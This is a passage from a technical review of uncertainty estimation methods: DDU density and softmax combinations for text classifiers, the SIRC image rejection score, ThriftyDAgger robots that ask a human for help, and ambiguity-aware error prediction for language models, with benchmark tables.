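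Vazhentsev and colleagues use the softmax score for unfamiliar texts, which directly contradicts DDU. They argue that networks can often make meaningful predictions outside the training data, so their class probabilities keep some value there. They also point out that some low-density texts are only slightly unusual.

Whether the softmax score is useful at low density depends on what makes the input unfamiliar. When a digit classifier is given an image of a shoe, its class probabilities are meaningless, however they are weighted. But when a toxic comment contains new slang, the correct label is still one of the network's classes, and a confident prediction may be more likely to be correct than an unconfident one. A system that mostly receives unusual examples of known classes therefore has more reason to use the softmax score at low density than one that often receives new classes.

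The experiments used ELECTRA and BERT, two pretrained language models with 110 million parameters each, on eight datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only one layer near the output, so their networks only partly follow DDU's method. The table shows some of the ELECTRA results, averaged over five training runs. Each value is the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Values in different rows aren't comparable.

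| Dataset | Softmax score | DDU density | HUQ with DDU density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27.2 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 71.0 | 76.3 | 63.9 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 112.1 | 170.7 | 110.1 |
| 20 News Groups (topics) | 433 | 398 | 371 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 3,529 | 4,711 | 3,514 |

The combination had the best average in 13 of the 16 comparisons, which covered two models on eight datasets. Density alone beat the softmax score in only six. On Jigsaw and Amazon, density alone did much worse than softmax, while the combination did about as well as softmax.

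Many of the improvements are smaller than the variation between training runs. HUQ also has an advantage over either score alone because its settings are tuned on labelled validation data. It becomes the softmax score if those settings treat every text as unfamiliar and give density no weight, and the density score if they give density all the weight. It should therefore seldom do much worse than the better of the two, provided the validation data resembles the texts it is later used on.

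The study also tried replacing DDU's density with either the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix or a robust version that fits each class with the minimum covariance determinant. None of the three Gaussian scores was best everywhere. On ParaDetox with ELECTRA, the robust score alone had an area of 9.0, compared with 15.3 for DDU's density. On the Amazon reviews, the robust score had an area of 5,759, compared with 4,711 for DDU's density.

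The more recent *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) also compares the Mahalanobis distance and hybrid scores on text classification with noise. Researchers therefore still use Gaussian features for text, although usually as one of several components.

### Combining scores without trusting the feature score too much

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) addresses a similar problem for images, where the system should accept familiar images that the classifier labels correctly and reject misclassified or novel ones. Its method, SIRC, adjusts a softmax score using information from the features.

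One version combines softmax entropy with a residual, which measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The residual is close to what DDU measures when a class has fewer training images than feature dimensions, although it is not a Gaussian density.

On all three networks tested, SIRC was generally better at separating novel images from correctly classified ones. It lost less than 0.2 points of AUROC at separating wrong answers from right ones on familiar images. Scores designed only to detect novelty did much worse on familiar images, with AUROCs ranging from about eight points below that of the highest softmax probability to about 50%, which is chance.

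The combination also reduces the effect of a poor feature score. On a set of colonoscopy images, ViM, a detector that uses the residual, had a false-positive rate about 30 points higher than a detector based on the network's raw class scores. SIRC with the same residual was less than one point worse than softmax entropy alone.

A single score that combines DDU's density with softmax entropy can rank inputs for rejection, but the user can't tell from it whether to ask for a training label or for more information about the input. One could use the combined score to decide whether to answer, then use the two original scores to decide what to do with the rejected inputs.

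### Robots that ask for help

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains robots to imitate a person and has them hand over control when either of two separate scores, novelty or risk, is too high. Novelty is how much several networks disagree about what the robot should do next, rather than a Gaussian feature density. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task, discounted so that later success counts for less.

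Risk is different from ambiguity. When a robot moves a spoon towards a person's mouth, the correct movement may be clear and the situation familiar, but a small error can still ruin the task. Two robots in a wide empty space might choose very different movements without either doing any harm. A score that measures only disagreement or entropy would misjudge the risk in both cases. Risk partly serves the same purpose as the penalty for an error in the earlier decision rule.

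As in DDU, the second score matters only if the input is familiar. The robot hands over control in any novel situation, so it uses its risk estimate only in situations like those it trained on, where the estimate is more reliable.

The user chooses how often the robot should ask for help, and the algorithm sets both thresholds from the situations the robot has visited. If the user allows requests in 1% of time steps, each threshold marks the top 1% of its own score. Together, the two triggers can fire in 1% to 2% of those steps, depending on how much they overlap. Setting the thresholds from situations the robot has visited is safer than setting them from training demonstrations, because the robot may reach situations that the demonstrations never covered.

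Hoque and colleagues also give a formula for the burden on the person who helps:

burden = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, and I is the number of actions the person takes per handover. With ten handovers, a switching time of 20 steps and five actions each, the burden is 250 steps. Five longer handovers with ten actions each require the same number of human actions but only 150 steps in total. To avoid frequent switching, the robot takes back control only when its risk is below the median and its chosen action is close to the person's.

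Likewise, interrupting an expert for every image a classifier flags can cost more than sending the images in a batch, unless the answers are urgent. The cost E in the earlier rule should therefore include the interruption as well as the labeling time.

The algorithm succeeded in every trial of a simulated task and a physical cable-routing task when it could still ask for help after training. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The algorithm improved human performance by 58% and robot performance by 80% over the next best algorithm. These figures compare complete systems, so the two triggers may not account for all of the improvement.

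### Ambiguous questions for language models

A language model faces a similar choice when someone asks it a question. If the question has several meanings, the model can ask which one the person intended. If the question is clear but the model lacks the information to answer it, rephrasing won't help, and the model should look up the answer or decline.

DDU doesn't transfer directly to this setting because it fits one Gaussian per class, and open-ended answers don't come from a fixed list of classes. Methods for language models usually compare several generated answers instead. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer.

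Semantic entropy alone can't distinguish an unclear question from missing knowledge, since either can produce varied answers. *probly* offers input clarification to separate them, which creates several clarified versions of the question. If the answers vary between versions but agree within each one, the original question was ambiguous. If they vary within a single version, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

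*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests whether information about a question's ambiguity helps predict wrong answers. The table shows its results for semantic entropy with Qwen3-14B, an open language model. A score of 1 means a perfect order for declining questions, 0 means a random order, and a negative score means an order worse than random.

| Questions | Semantic entropy alone | With estimated ambiguity | With known ambiguity |
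|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| NCQA | 0.09 | −0.55 | 0.96 |

On the first two sets, the estimate helped more than the true ambiguity labels, so it probably also reflected other signs of an error. On NCQA, the true labels gave an almost perfect order, but the estimate made the order much worse than random. An estimated ambiguity score can therefore be very useful on one set of questions and harmful on another where the estimate fails.

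The results were steadier when the method used all the uncertainty scores together. Adding estimated ambiguity then raised the result from 0.79 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and from 0.50 to 0.53 on NCQA, while the rounded result on AmbigQA stayed at 0.56. These results support treating ambiguity separately, but they give no evidence about DDU's way of measuring novelty because none of the individual scores is a Gaussian feature density.
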